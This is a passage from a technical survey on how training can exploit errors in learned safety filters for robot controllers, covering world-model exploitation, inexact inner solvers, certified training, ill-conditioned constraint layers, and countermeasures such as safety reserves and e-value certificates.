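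Jakobi and colleagues wrote about the gap between simulated and real robots in 1995, before the problem had its current name. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces that name to work by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and by Janner and colleagues, and notes that controllers optimized in simulation routinely exploit differences between the simulation and real physics. It also gives a formal definition based on *value inversion*, which occurs when one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. Under this definition, a model with large errors is not exploitable if the errors leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

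*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measured how a policy exploited errors in a learned model of a team battle game with ten heroes. The policy trained on episodes of 1,400 time steps that the model generated. The model reproduced the towers and total damage well, but heroes died 2.4 times less often than in real games, and only 17% of real stuns occurred. As training continued, the policy learned to stop fighting. Its kills, deaths and wins in real games all fell, but no measurement inside the model showed the decline. Retraining the model on the policy's latest real games corrected the model in the situations that the policy reached.

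The policy fought less even though the model underestimated the danger of fighting. The direction of a model's average error is therefore a poor predictor of the behaviour that training will produce, and the same may be true of a safety critic.

Model exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that optimizes actions through a learned model. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three seeds, with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step kept errors from accumulating, and notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

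A policy that trains behind a safety critic in the real environment or an accurate simulator receives correct rewards, and only the filter's constraint is wrong. If a violation lowers the reward, training discourages the behaviour that caused it. A policy that trains inside a world model may not get this correction, because the violation may never occur in the model. A policy behind a learned filter is closest to that situation when violations don't reduce its reward during training, as with the cart in *FAITH*, or when it also trains in a learned model that shares the critic's errors.

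## Relaxed, truncated and ill-conditioned inner solvers

Even a filter with an accurate constraint may solve its problem inexactly. It may solve an easier version, stop early, or involve equations that its software cannot solve reliably. None of the filter studies described so far isolated the effect of such errors on training. But researchers in other areas of machine learning also put inexact computations inside a training loop, and have measured what happens when exact ones replace them.

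### Relaxed choices and rounding

Suppose a robot must pass a pillar on the left or on the right. An either-or choice is not differentiable, so a designer might let a weight w vary from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and steer along the weighted average of the two paths. This relaxation is permissive because it adds unsafe options to the two safe ones. For example, w = 0.5 leads straight into the pillar. That is also the shortest route, so an objective that rewards speed favours it. If the filter rounds w to 0 or 1 before acting, the robot avoids the pillar, but the policy has been trained for a path the robot can never take.

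*Differentiable architecture search*, or DARTS, has the same structure. It designs a neural network by choosing an operation for each connection, such as a convolution or a skip connection, which simply copies its input. During the search, each connection computes a weighted average of all the candidates,

output = Σ p_o · o(z), with p_o = exp(α_o)/Σ exp(α_o′),

where z is the input and o runs over the operations. The outer level adjusts the architecture parameters α to reduce the loss on validation data, and the inner level adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on training data. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights and discards the rest.

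The outer optimizer scores the mixture, so nothing in its objective favours an α that rounds well. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) measured the effect of rounding on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The mixture classified 87.87% of validation images correctly, but after rounding, with the remaining weights unchanged, accuracy fell to 10.34%, about the same as guessing. Each layer had been trained on a blend of inputs that rounding changed, and the mismatch grew from layer to layer. Developers normally retrain the rounded network, which recovers much of the accuracy, so the drop measures the relaxation's error rather than the final network's quality.

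*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) shows how this mismatch can develop during training. The researchers built a search space of 81 architectures and trained all of them in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best one, but its choices got worse from around epoch 40, while the mixture's validation error levelled off at a low value. The choices of a random search that also shared weights between architectures stayed roughly constant in quality, and its final choice was better than that of DARTS. In another search space, one of the two candidate operations replaced its input with random noise, and DARTS selected that operation for five of eight connections.

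This resembles exploitation, because the approximate system's score did not fall while the exact system got worse. But rounding may not be the only cause, since Zela and colleagues conclude that the architecture parameters also overfit the validation data, which could happen without any relaxation.

They traced much of the damage to the curvature of the validation loss as a function of α. If α is at a minimum and rounding moves it by Δ, the loss rises by about

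½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λ‖Δ‖²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and λ is its largest eigenvalue. For a move of length 1, the loss can rise by at most about 0.05 if λ is 0.1, but by up to 0.5 if λ is 1. Across 24 architectures from one search space, λ and the final test error had a correlation of 0.867. The bounds for inexact hypergradients, by contrast, weaken when the inner problem has too little curvature. Here the trouble comes from too much curvature in the outer loss.

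Stopping the search when λ began rising sharply gave better results. In the search space with the noise operation, it reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.95% to 4.17%. Regularizing the inner training more strongly also kept λ low. When the task was to estimate depth from pairs of images, stronger data augmentation raised the mixture's validation error from 4.49 to 7.45 but lowered the final network's test error from 3.83 to 2.33. The score the search optimizes can therefore be a poor guide to the result after rounding.

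Low curvature limits the damage from rounding α, but high curvature does not guarantee damage, because rounding may move α in a flat direction. *DARTS-* (2020) reports two searches with similarly high eigenvalues, 0.52 and 0.42, whose final networks reached accuracies of 94.84% and 97.58%, so a monitor based on curvature alone would have given similar readings for both.

Newer methods shrink the gap by making training more like the final system. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every neuron must become one of 16 logic gates, such as AND or OR. The gates have no weights to retrain after rounding, so any loss of accuracy remains. That loss was about 3% on CIFAR-10 with the usual softmax mixture. The paper's method adds random noise to the gate scores, runs only the highest-scoring gate, and uses the smooth mixture only to compute derivatives.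 It removed 98% of the gap.

The noise helps because it penalizes curvature. For noise from the Gumbel distribution and a temperature τ, the average loss is approximately

L + (π²/12τ²) tr(H),

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. An optimizer that minimizes this average prefers flat regions, where rounding does less harm. Running one real gate in the forward pass reduced the gap further, at the cost of slightly slower training. Like the Jacobian-free method described earlier, it approximates the derivative but not the output.

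Relaxation errors in recent architecture searches are often small. *PEML* (2026) reports a drop of 0.7 points on a set of language tasks when the search rounds an ordinary softmax mixture, and 0.6 points with added Gumbel noise. Choosing one option in each forward pass gave the largest drop, 1.1 points, so the technique that helped with logic gates does not always give the smallest error. *DASH* (2026), which chooses an attention mechanism for each layer of a language model, gradually lowers the temperature of the softmax. With scores of 1 and 0 for two options, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993 and 0.007. Rounding therefore changes little by the end of the search, and *DASH* then trains the rounded model again.

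### Training through sound bounds

Neural network verification uses conservative relaxations. A typical verifier tries to prove that no small change to an image can change the label a network gives it. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation* (IBP), computes an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron could take. The intervals ignore relations between neurons, so they allow combinations of values that cannot occur. The verifier may therefore fail to certify a robust network, but it never certifies one that isn't robust.

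*Certified training* puts these bounds inside the training loop and minimizes the worst loss they allow. That loss equals the true worst-case loss plus the verifier's overestimate, so training can reduce either one. Suppose two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, both copy an input x, which can vary by ε in each direction, and the output is h₁ − 0.5h₂. The output equals 0.5x, so it varies by 0.5ε. IBP treats the two neurons as independent and adds their contributions to get 1.5ε. If training changes the output to 0.5h₁, the network computes the same function, but the bound shrinks to 0.5ε, which is exact.

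Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this effect as *tightness*, the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width. For a network of linear layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, it compares

|W_L ⋯ W₁|ε with |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε,

where the bars make every entry positive. The first expression lets positive and negative terms cancel and the second does not. Untrained networks become less tight as they grow wider or deeper. Training with IBP raised tightness almost to 1, and training methods that did not use IBP barely changed it.

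A sound bound keeps e from falling below zero, so training that follows the envelope formula's incentive can only remove caution.

Exact bounds reduce accuracy because they leave the network little freedom. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, if the combined weight matrix has no zero entries, exact bounds leave only 2d − 1 of its d² signs free. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100. A controller trained through a cautious filter might likewise become easy to certify partly by becoming simpler and less capable.

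Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds can train worse networks, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained the same small network to recognize handwritten digits with five kinds of bounds. The table uses their tightness score, which measures how much each method can certify on an ordinary network.

| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Images certified after training (%) |
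|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

They prove that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter bound would do at least as well, so the problem must lie in the optimization. Some tight bounds jump as the weights change. Take a neuron that outputs max(0, x + w), with x between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds it from below by 0 if w ≤ 0, and by x + w if w is positive. As w rises past zero, the guaranteed minimum therefore drops from 0 to −1, although the true minimum remains 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

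DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in a much more complicated way than IBP's. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP bounds are piecewise linear. For DeepZ, Jovanović and colleagues derive a ratio of polynomials whose degree could reach 60,000 in a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons each. A loss built on such bounds can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

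*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation. Averaging the loss over random disturbances smooths out jumps and sharp bends. With this smoothing, training with tight bounds outperformed the best earlier methods in many settings on the same network architecture. The most accurate approximation of a safety filter may likewise not be the easiest to train through.

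The best current methods no longer train on sound bounds alone. According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the leading losses combine them with *adversarial training*, which uses the worst input that a search can find. The search may miss something worse, so its estimate of the danger is permissive. One such loss is based on the weighted average

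(1 − α)z_adv + αz_IBP,

where z is the margin by which the correct label wins, first for the input that the search found and then for the IBP bound. A slower and more precise verifier checks the network after training. De Palma improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness further by having the network imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

Here the guarantee comes from the final check, so the training loss does not have to be sound. If training exploited the permissive part of the loss, the verifier would certify fewer inputs, but it would not certify an unsafe one. Adversarial training alone offers no such protection. Mao and colleagues note that networks trained this way are sometimes vulnerable to attacks stronger than those used in training.

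### Approximations that stay inside the constraint

A solver can also avoid permissive error by approaching the boundary from the safe side. *Interior-point methods* add a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary. This logarithmic barrier is not a barrier function in the earlier sense. For the cruise-control filter with a ceiling of 1.9 m/s², the problem becomes

minimize (u − u⁰)² − γ ln(1.9 − u),

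where γ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(u⁰ − u)(1.9 − u) = γ/2.

For a proposal of 2.5 m/s², the filter returns 1.83 if γ is 0.1 and 1.89 if γ is 0.01. With γ = 0.1, the policy can raise the filtered action from 1.83 to 1.897 by proposing 20, but no proposal can push it past 1.9. Training can therefore use up the safety margin that the approximation adds, but it cannot make the action violate the filter's constraint.

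Jin, Mou and Pappas (2021) extend this idea to whole trajectories and to both levels of a bilevel problem in *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*. They prove that for small enough γ, the approximate trajectory stays strictly inside the constraints, and that the trajectory and its derivatives approach the exact ones as γ goes to zero. A second barrier, in the outer problem, keeps trajectories near the outer solution within the task's own limits. Among other conditions, the proofs require that the active constraints have linearly independent gradients and that each active inequality has a positive multiplier.

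In simulations, neural network policies for a robot arm and a quadrotor respected the control limits at every iteration of training (1,500 for the arm and 2,000 for the quadrotor), whereas training without constraints produced violations. The barrier also made derivatives more reliable. Differentiating the exact constrained problem made training unstable on some tasks, because constraints switched on and off between iterations and the active ones were hard to identify.

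The method needs a safe starting point, because the logarithm is undefined outside the permitted set. Its guarantee also covers only solver error, not model error.

### Solvers that stop early

For a solver that stops early, the direction of the error depends on where it starts. Suppose the cruise-control filter starts at the proposal and halves the remaining distance to the ceiling of 1.9 m/s² at each step. After three steps, a proposal of 2.5 becomes 1.975 and a proposal of 20 becomes 4.16, whereas an exact projection would return 1.9 for both. The derivative of the output with respect to the proposal is 1/8, so a policy that earns reward for speed learns to make more extreme proposals. If the solver instead starts from braking at 3 m/s² and moves up, it reaches 1.29 after three steps, which is too cautious but doesn't depend on the proposal.

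Stopping early can also bias the parameters that the outer optimizer selects. *Short-horizon bias* occurs when someone tunes a setting on shortened runs and then uses it for long ones. The standard example is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Consider a loss with one steep direction and one flat direction,

L = ½x² + ½(0.01)y²,

where training starts at x = 0 and y = 10. Each measured gradient in the steep direction contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After T steps with learning rate η, the expected loss is

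η(1 − (1 − η)²ᵀ)/(2(2 − η)) + ½(1 − 0.01η)²ᵀ.

The first term is the harm from noise in the steep direction, which builds up within a few steps. The second is the remaining loss in the flat direction, which falls slowly. The best rate is about 0.012 for a run of 10 steps and about 0.175 for a run of 1,000.

| Learning rate | Expected loss after 10 steps | Expected loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
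| 0.012 | 0.499 | 0.40 |
| 0.175 | 0.530 | 0.06 |

The short run makes the higher rate look harmful because the loss rises from its initial value of 0.5. An outer optimizer that differentiates through the short run would therefore choose a rate about 15 times too small, even with exact gradients. In meta-learning, this could favour learners that adapt too little. A small update is cautious if the starting policy is safe, but it may leave the policy driving too fast if the new task requires slower driving.

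Truncating the hypergradient has a similar effect. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, examine a common shortcut that approximates the inverse of the inner curvature matrix by the first K terms of a series. In a direction with curvature h, the sum is

(1 − (1 − αh)ᴷ)/h,

where α is a step size, and the exact inverse is 1/h. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, the approximation is 0.65 instead of 1 for h = 1, but only about 1 instead of 100 for h = 0.01. The outer optimizer then hardly notices how the inner solution responds in flat directions.

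Vicol and colleagues study inner problems with many equally good solutions, which are common when a neural network has more parameters than data points. In these problems, where the inner solver starts and when it is truncated can strongly affect which outer solution training finds. Checking the inner loss against a tolerance doesn't detect this effect, since every candidate solution passes the check.

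A related problem appears when a system trains with a fixed number of solver steps and later runs for longer. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the answer at the training length is right, which can make the fully solved answer wrong. Suppose a filter learns its acceleration limit b by imitating an expert that drives at the true safe limit of 1.9 m/s². The solver starts at zero and covers a fifth of the remaining distance to b at each step. After five steps, it has reached

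(1 − 0.8⁵)b ≈ 0.67b,

so training sets b to about 2.83 to make the output match the expert. The filter is safe at the length it trained with. If an engineer later installs a faster computer and allows ten steps, the output rises to 2.52, and a full solution gives 2.83. Better solving makes the filter more dangerous. If the solver had started above the limit, the same training would have produced a b that was too low, and extra steps would have made the filter too cautious.

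This dependence on solver length is not exploitation as long as the objective is to match a safe expert, because that objective does not reward pushing the output past 1.9. An objective that also rewards speed would reward this. In either case, testing the filter at several solver lengths would show that the value of b is wrong.

Many programs save time by starting each solve from the previous answer, a *warm start* that Jin and colleagues recommend for long trajectories. A warm start also lets information accumulate in the inner solution. Vicol and colleagues demonstrate this with *dataset distillation*, which replaces a large data set with a few synthetic points. The outer optimizer moves the points, and the inner level trains a classifier on them. The classifier keeps some of what it learned from the points' earlier positions, so it can learn a complicated boundary from just two moving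 points. A new classifier trained only on their final positions would lack that information.

A warm-started solver begins from its previous solution, so the filter may respond differently to the same state and proposal depending on earlier steps. If the solver stops before converging, a policy could influence the current error through its earlier proposals. Restarting the solver from the same initial point at every step of a test would show how much of the policy's score depends on this history.

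### Nearly singular constraints

Some inner problems become so sensitive that the solver cannot return a meaningful answer. Suppose a filter must satisfy two equations,

u₁ + u₂ = 1 and u₁ + 1.001u₂ = 2.

The only solution is u₁ = −999 and u₂ = 1,000. If the coefficient 1.001 changes to 1, the equations contradict each other and no solution exists. The *condition number* of the constraint matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, and the singular values describe how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Here the condition number is about 4,000. It becomes infinite when the matrix is singular, which means that the matrix shrinks vectors in some direction to zero.

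Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, studied neural networks whose last layer solves a quadratic program, as a projection filter does. The earlier layers supply a matrix A and a vector b, and the solution must satisfy Ax = b. If A is singular or nearly so, the solver can return NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. Software that receives NaN instead of an acceleration or a steering angle may behave unpredictably.

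They first searched for inputs that cause this failure, with full access to the trained network. They tested two synthetic assignment tasks, a variant of Sudoku that the network reads from an image, and speed planning for a car. The most effective of their three search methods succeeded in 100% of cases on three of these problems and in 98% on the fourth. The other two methods were much less reliable, and both failed every time on speed planning. These rates show that failure-causing inputs exist, but they don't measure how often a car would encounter one.

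The repair caps the condition number of A at B. It computes the singular value decomposition of A, raises any singular value below σ_max/B to that level, where σ_max is the largest, and rebuilds the matrix. No search produced an undefined output with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200. The repair took less than twice as long as the optimization itself.

But the solver now solves a different problem. The repair can change A by as much as σ_max/B, and Wong and colleagues show that the relative error in the solution can be as large as the original condition number divided by B. In the two-equation example, B = 2 gives u₁ = 0.25 and u₂ = 1.25, so the left sides of the original equations are both about 1.5 instead of 1 and 2. The repair has replaced a solver error with a model error that may allow actions the original constraints forbid, so a safety filter that uses the repair should check the returned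 action against those constraints.

The speed-planning task also showed how such layers behave in ordinary training, without deliberate search. The network received an image of a traffic sign, the car's speed, and its distances to the destination and to the car ahead. It turned the sign into equations, and the solver then chose an acceleration and a target speed. The loss combined collision risk, traffic violations, discomfort and delay. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the loss on held-out data over 30 training runs.

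| Maximum condition number | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 7,928.76 ± 38,565 |
| 200 | 1,381.9 ± 6,905.5 |
| 100 | 117.8 ± 443 |
| 10 | 83.3 ± 404.8 |
| 2 | 6.64 ± 3.52 |

Without the repair, the standard deviation is almost five times the mean. With 30 runs, that can happen only if very few runs account for most of the total. The repair therefore seems to have prevented rare but extreme failures, and the averages don't imply that a typical run without it was a thousand times worse. The tightest bound was not best on every task. On one synthetic task, the loss was 4.43 without the repair, 6.41 with B = 2 and 3.93 with B = 200.

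Training was even less reliable with ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs zero for any negative input. Only 12.8% of the undefended speed-planning runs finished successfully. The successful runs had a lower average loss than runs with the repair, but this comparison leaves out the failed runs.

In the ReLU experiments, on average across all models, 38.6% of the solver's outputs violated constraints that Wong and colleagues had written into the problem, such as the rule that speed cannot be negative. When no solution satisfies all the constraints, the solver library they used, qpth, can return an ordinary-looking number without a warning. Another solver correctly reported that a test problem of this kind had no solution. The average includes models with the repair, which bounds the condition number of the equations but does not ensure that the equations and inequalities can be satisfied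 together.

A silent violation is a finite but wrong output, so it has a score, and if it scores well, an outer optimizer can make such violations more common. An undefined output has no score or defined derivative, so gradient training gets no signal to produce more of them, and the run usually breaks down. In the speed-planning loss, the penalty for breaking a sign's limit was zero at every speed below the limit, including negative speeds, so it did not discourage these violations. Wong and colleagues report the average violation rate but not how it changed during training, so we cannot tell from that average whether training exploited the solver.

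How the software handles a solver failure can change the policy's incentive. If the filter passes the proposed action through unchanged, the failure is a permissive error and the step is scored as usual, so a policy that earns more without the filter could learn to visit states where the solver fails. If the filter brakes instead, and braking reduces reward, training discourages those states. But braking isn't always safe, and Wong and colleagues argue that no fixed rule can supply a safe default in every traffic situation.

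## How exploitation can be prevented and measured

Training can exploit a filter only if the filter wrongly allows some unsafe actions, the outer parameters affect how often or how strongly that error matters, and the error can improve the objective value. Penalizing true violations removes that gain, as explained earlier. The countermeasures below mostly reduce the error or limit training's influence over it.

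### Margins that cover the gap

A barrier filter that works in discrete time predicts the safety margin after the next step. Let h be the current margin, ĥ the predicted one and h′ the one that actually results. The ordinary filter requires ĥ ≥ (1 − k)h, where k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the system may lose in one step. The robust version subtracts a reserve c from the prediction:

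ĥ − c ≥ (1 − k)h.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, call the shortfall Y = max(0, ĥ − h′) the barrier loss. If Y is at most c, then h′ ≥ ĥ − c ≥ (1 − k)h, so the true condition holds too. With g = (1 − k)h − h′ and ĝ = (1 − k)h − ĥ + c, the gap is

e = c − (ĥ − h′).

A reserve c that covers the largest possible shortfall rules out permissive error. Training can still move toward states where the shortfall uses up most of the reserve, but the shortfall cannot exceed it, whether or not training uses gradients. This guarantee assumes that c covers the shortfall at every state and action that training might reach, and that some action always satisfies the tightened condition. The trained parameters θ must also exclude c, because an optimizer that can adjust c gains by reducing it wherever the constraint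 binds.

Trakas and colleagues measured how much a reserve slows a wheeled robot in a simulated maze, where an unknown disturbance pushed the robot by up to 1 cm per time step. Without a reserve, the robot needed 48.7 seconds on average, and the true barrier condition failed in 24.9% of steps. In those steps, the margin shrank faster than the filter allows, which need not lead to a collision. With a reserve of 1 cm, the condition never failed, but the robot took 54.4 seconds, about 12% longer.

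### Step limits and acceptance tests

A reserve has to cover the worst error, and a step limit reduces that error. If the true constraint has a curvature of at most M in every direction, its linearization is off by at most ½M‖Δ‖² at a distance ‖Δ‖ from the tangent point. Halving the permitted distance therefore cuts the necessary reserve to a quarter. This is how a step limit and a small tightening together removed the violation in the worked example with u².

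Designers often don't know M. They can instead compare the actual change in the constraint with the predicted one,

ratio = (g(z + Δ) − g(z))/(aᵀΔ),

where z is the current point and a is the gradient of g there. A ratio of 1 means that the linearization predicted the change correctly. For the policy described earlier with a cost of 9 + 2Δ + 5Δ², the ratio is 1 + 2.5Δ. A step of 0.5 raises the cost by 2.25 instead of the predicted 1, and a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.25 instead of 0.2. A trust-region method can shorten its step limit when the ratio is far from 1 and lengthen it when the two changes agree.

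A ratio above 1 indicates permissive error if the linearization predicts an increase in g, and a ratio below 1 does if it predicts a decrease. For steps along the boundary, the predicted change is zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, when the circling robot moves sideways at 4 m/s with a time step of 0.1 s, the predicted margin does not change, but the actual margin falls by 0.16. A test should therefore also limit the absolute difference between the actual and predicted changes.

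Computing the ratio requires the true constraint, and a training procedure that has the true constraint can also reject any update that violates it. If training starts from a safe policy and every accepted update passes an accurate check, all the resulting policies are safe wherever the check applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) similarly corrects harmful updates to a network's weights. In a small test, the network had to learn a curve that broke a constraint on part of the interval from −3 to 3, and the method enforced the constraint at 64 evenly spaced points. The trained network followed the curve where it was safe and levelled off at the limit elsewhere, without violations.

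Checking only isolated points can miss violations between them. Neighbouring points in this test are about 0.095 apart, so if the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance, it could reach about 0.048L between two points that pass.

Checks based on trial runs can also pass a faulty policy by chance. If 200 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of passing such a check. If the optimizer submits 20 such policies, each with fresh test runs, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. An acceptance test inside the training loop must therefore require stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows.

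### Freezing the filter's coefficients

A developer can have the software treat the filter's coefficients as constants when it computes gradients, so optimizing the score cannot directly raise α or lower q. *FAITH* achieves this separation by training the policy only on the task reward and the filter only on a safety loss, and by keeping the filter fixed during each policy update.

This guarantees that the reward gradient does not loosen the filter, but the policy can still move to states where a frozen filter is permissive, as in the wall and lane examples. Someone also has to choose the frozen values, and choosing them by performance can favour a lax filter even without a gradient. In *FAITH*'s cart task, one of the filters ignores the limit on acceleration. Raising that filter's coefficient from 0.5 to 3 and training a new policy improved the return from −241 to −187 but reduced the share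 of safe episodes from 99.95% to zero.

A similar filter on *FAITH*'s humanoid walking task shows the same trade-off with a policy that stayed fixed.

| Filter coefficient | Safe episodes (%) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95 | 2,094 |
| 0.1 | 99.95 | 2,182 |
| 1 | 99.71 | 2,362 |
| 5 | 94.80 | 2,373 |

Raising the setting from 1 to 5 increased the return by only 0.5% but made unsafe episodes 18 times as common. A developer who compared these settings by return alone would choose 5.

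Designers can freeze the filter's coefficients without blocking the derivative with respect to the policy's proposal, and distorting that derivative can harm learning. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trains a four-legged robot to navigate among obstacles through a filter that tests whether the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision. The filter checks 120 laser readings at 20 future moments, merges these 2,400 conditions and a few others into a single smooth one, and projects the command onto it. Its design parameters are fixed, and the policy receives the exact derivative of the projection. Replacing this derivative with the identity matrix lowered the success rate in an environment unlike the training one from 61.4% to 6.2%. This drop reflects damage to learning and does not measure a change in permissive error.

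### Penalties on interventions

Penalizing the distance between the proposed and filtered actions can make a policy less dependent on its filter, as it did on Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for dependence by switching off the projection layer of a trained quadrotor policy that had to stay below a ceiling. The paper concludes that the network had learned to perform the task through the layer and had not internalized the limit.

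These penalties ignore any action that the filter wrongly permits, so they offer no guarantee about the true constraint. They can even steer a policy toward the filter's errors. Suppose the robot near the wall proposes 2 m/s toward it. Where the cap is 0.5 m/s, the squared correction is 2.25. Further on, the cap rises to 0.9 m/s although the safe speed is still 0.5 m/s, and the squared correction falls to 1.21. Until the policy learns to propose speeds at or below the cap, the penalty adds a reason to drive to the stretch where the cap is too high.

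A fall in interventions can mean that the optimizer has learned to act more safely or that it has learned to exploit the filter's errors. Suppose the filter corrects 200 of every 1,000 actions before training and 20 afterwards, while the unsafe actions it permits rise from 5 to 60. A developer who tracks only corrections would see a tenfold improvement, although violations have become twelve times as common. An independent check of the actions that the filter passes would reveal the increase.

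### Refitting the filter

If a policy moves to states where the filter is inaccurate, the developer can retrain the filter on data from those states. *FAITH* does this throughout training, using a large store of past transitions. But data from the current policy may not be enough. On the simulated car, safety was 100% when the store also included episodes steered by the backup controller, and 97.66% when it did not. Safety also fell when *FAITH*'s policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections. The researchers suspect that the policy's unsafe actions filled the store and made a good filter harder to learn.

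Refitting can correct an error only after the policy has reached it, so some violations may occur first. How large the error becomes in the meantime depends on how far the policy moves between refits. Take the cart whose true stopping distance is v²/2, and suppose that each refit gives the correct distance and slope at the highest speed V in the data. If the filter extrapolates from there in a straight line, it underestimates the stopping distance at a higher speed v by

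(v − V)²/2.

The error is 0.5 cm if the policy speeds up by 0.1 m/s before the next refit, and 12.5 cm if it speeds up by 0.5 m/s. A small reserve can therefore cover the error if the policy's change between refits is limited. In practice, a neural network may extrapolate less predictably than a straight line, and it may forget old failures, as Ju and colleagues warn. *FAITH* and similar methods therefore have no formal guarantee of this kind.

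### Why a test before training can mislead

An engineer might choose the reserve c by running the current policy, recording the shortfalls, and taking a value that covers 95% of them. *Conformal prediction*, a common statistical method, guarantees this coverage on average for new runs that resemble the recorded ones. Training changes the policy, so later runs may not resemble the recorded ones, and the guarantee may not apply to them.

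For the circling robot, holding each action for 0.1 s makes the actual margin fall short of the prediction by 0.01‖u‖². If the robot drives at no more than 0.5 m/s during the test, a reserve of 0.0025 covers every recorded step. If training then raises its speed to 2 m/s, the shortfall is 0.04 at every step, and the reserve that was sufficient for the old policy covers none of them. Thind and colleagues' margins fell short in a similar way at the points their optimizer chose.

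Repeating the test after each policy update helps, but it requires many new runs each time. Trakas and colleagues also point out a circular dependence. The engineer has to choose the reserve before observing the shortfall, but the reserve affects the action, which affects the shortfall.

### Certificates that allow for dependent data

Trakas and colleagues address this problem with *e-values*, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. They start with a large reserve that is known to be sufficient and look for a smaller one during operation. For each candidate c, the hypothesis is that the risk of a shortfall above c is at least p at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The evidence against it starts at 1. After each step, the program multiplies it by

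1 + s(p − Z),

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and s is a chosen stake. With p = 10% and s = 0.5, the evidence grows by 5% after a step without an excess and falls by 45% after a step with one.

If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1 at every step, whatever the controller did before. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a game with no favourable bets, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. It would reach 20 after a run of 62 steps without an excess. The 5% bound does not require independent steps or a fixed policy. It is also *anytime-valid*, meaning that it still holds if the engineer checks the evidence after every step and stops as soon as it is high enough.

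The certificate has an important limitation: it shows only that the risk was below p at some point during the test. In an illustration with simulated stock losses, the test certified a threshold of 2.3% on day 725, but the risk of a larger loss later rose above the 5% limit again. To use a certificate for control, Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on how much the risk can have increased since then:

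L_x × (change in state) + L_u × (change in action) + drift in the disturbance.

The filter uses a certified reserve only while the largest value of this bound over the test period fits within a buffer between p and the final risk limit. New tests start at regular intervals to replace certificates that no longer qualify. Each later test needs stronger evidence, to keep the total chance of a false certificate within a fixed cap. With a cap of 20%, the evidence must reach about 10 in the first test and about 670 in the tenth.

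Several rules were compared in 200 simulated drives through a corridor with cones, where the full reserve was 2 cm. The certified versions had a final risk limit of 30% per step and were designed to stay within it for a whole drive with at least 80% probability. The two adaptive rules, ACI and quantile tracking, were designed only to keep the long-run frequency of excesses near 30%.

| Rule for the reserve | Mean reserve (share of full) | Time to goal (s) | Steps that fail the barrier condition (%) | Drives that exceed the risk limit at some step (%) |
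|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 100 |
| ACI | 0.22 | 33.1 | 17.7 | 100 |
| Quantile tracking | 0.30 | 33.4 | 15.2 | 100 |
| Certified, tightest risk bounds | 0.50 | 33.9 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Certified, loosest risk bounds | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Full reserve | 1.00 | 35.9 | 0 | 0 |

Certification recovered more than half of the time lost to the full reserve when the risk bounds were tight, and less than a quarter when they were loose. The guarantee is weak because the shortfall may exceed the reserve in up to 30% of cases at each step. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that a robot leaves the safe set during a drive. With these settings, the bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds, so it is uninformative for a whole drive. In the simulations, every robot with a certified reserve reached the goal without a collision.

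These simulations don't test resistance to exploitation, because nothing in them was learning and the disturbance did not depend on the robot's behaviour. The theory, however, allows the policy to change. If training moves the policy far from the states and actions of the test period, the risk bound grows, the certificate lapses and the filter returns to the full reserve. Training then reduces performance rather than safety, provided that L_x, L_u and the drift bound are correct.

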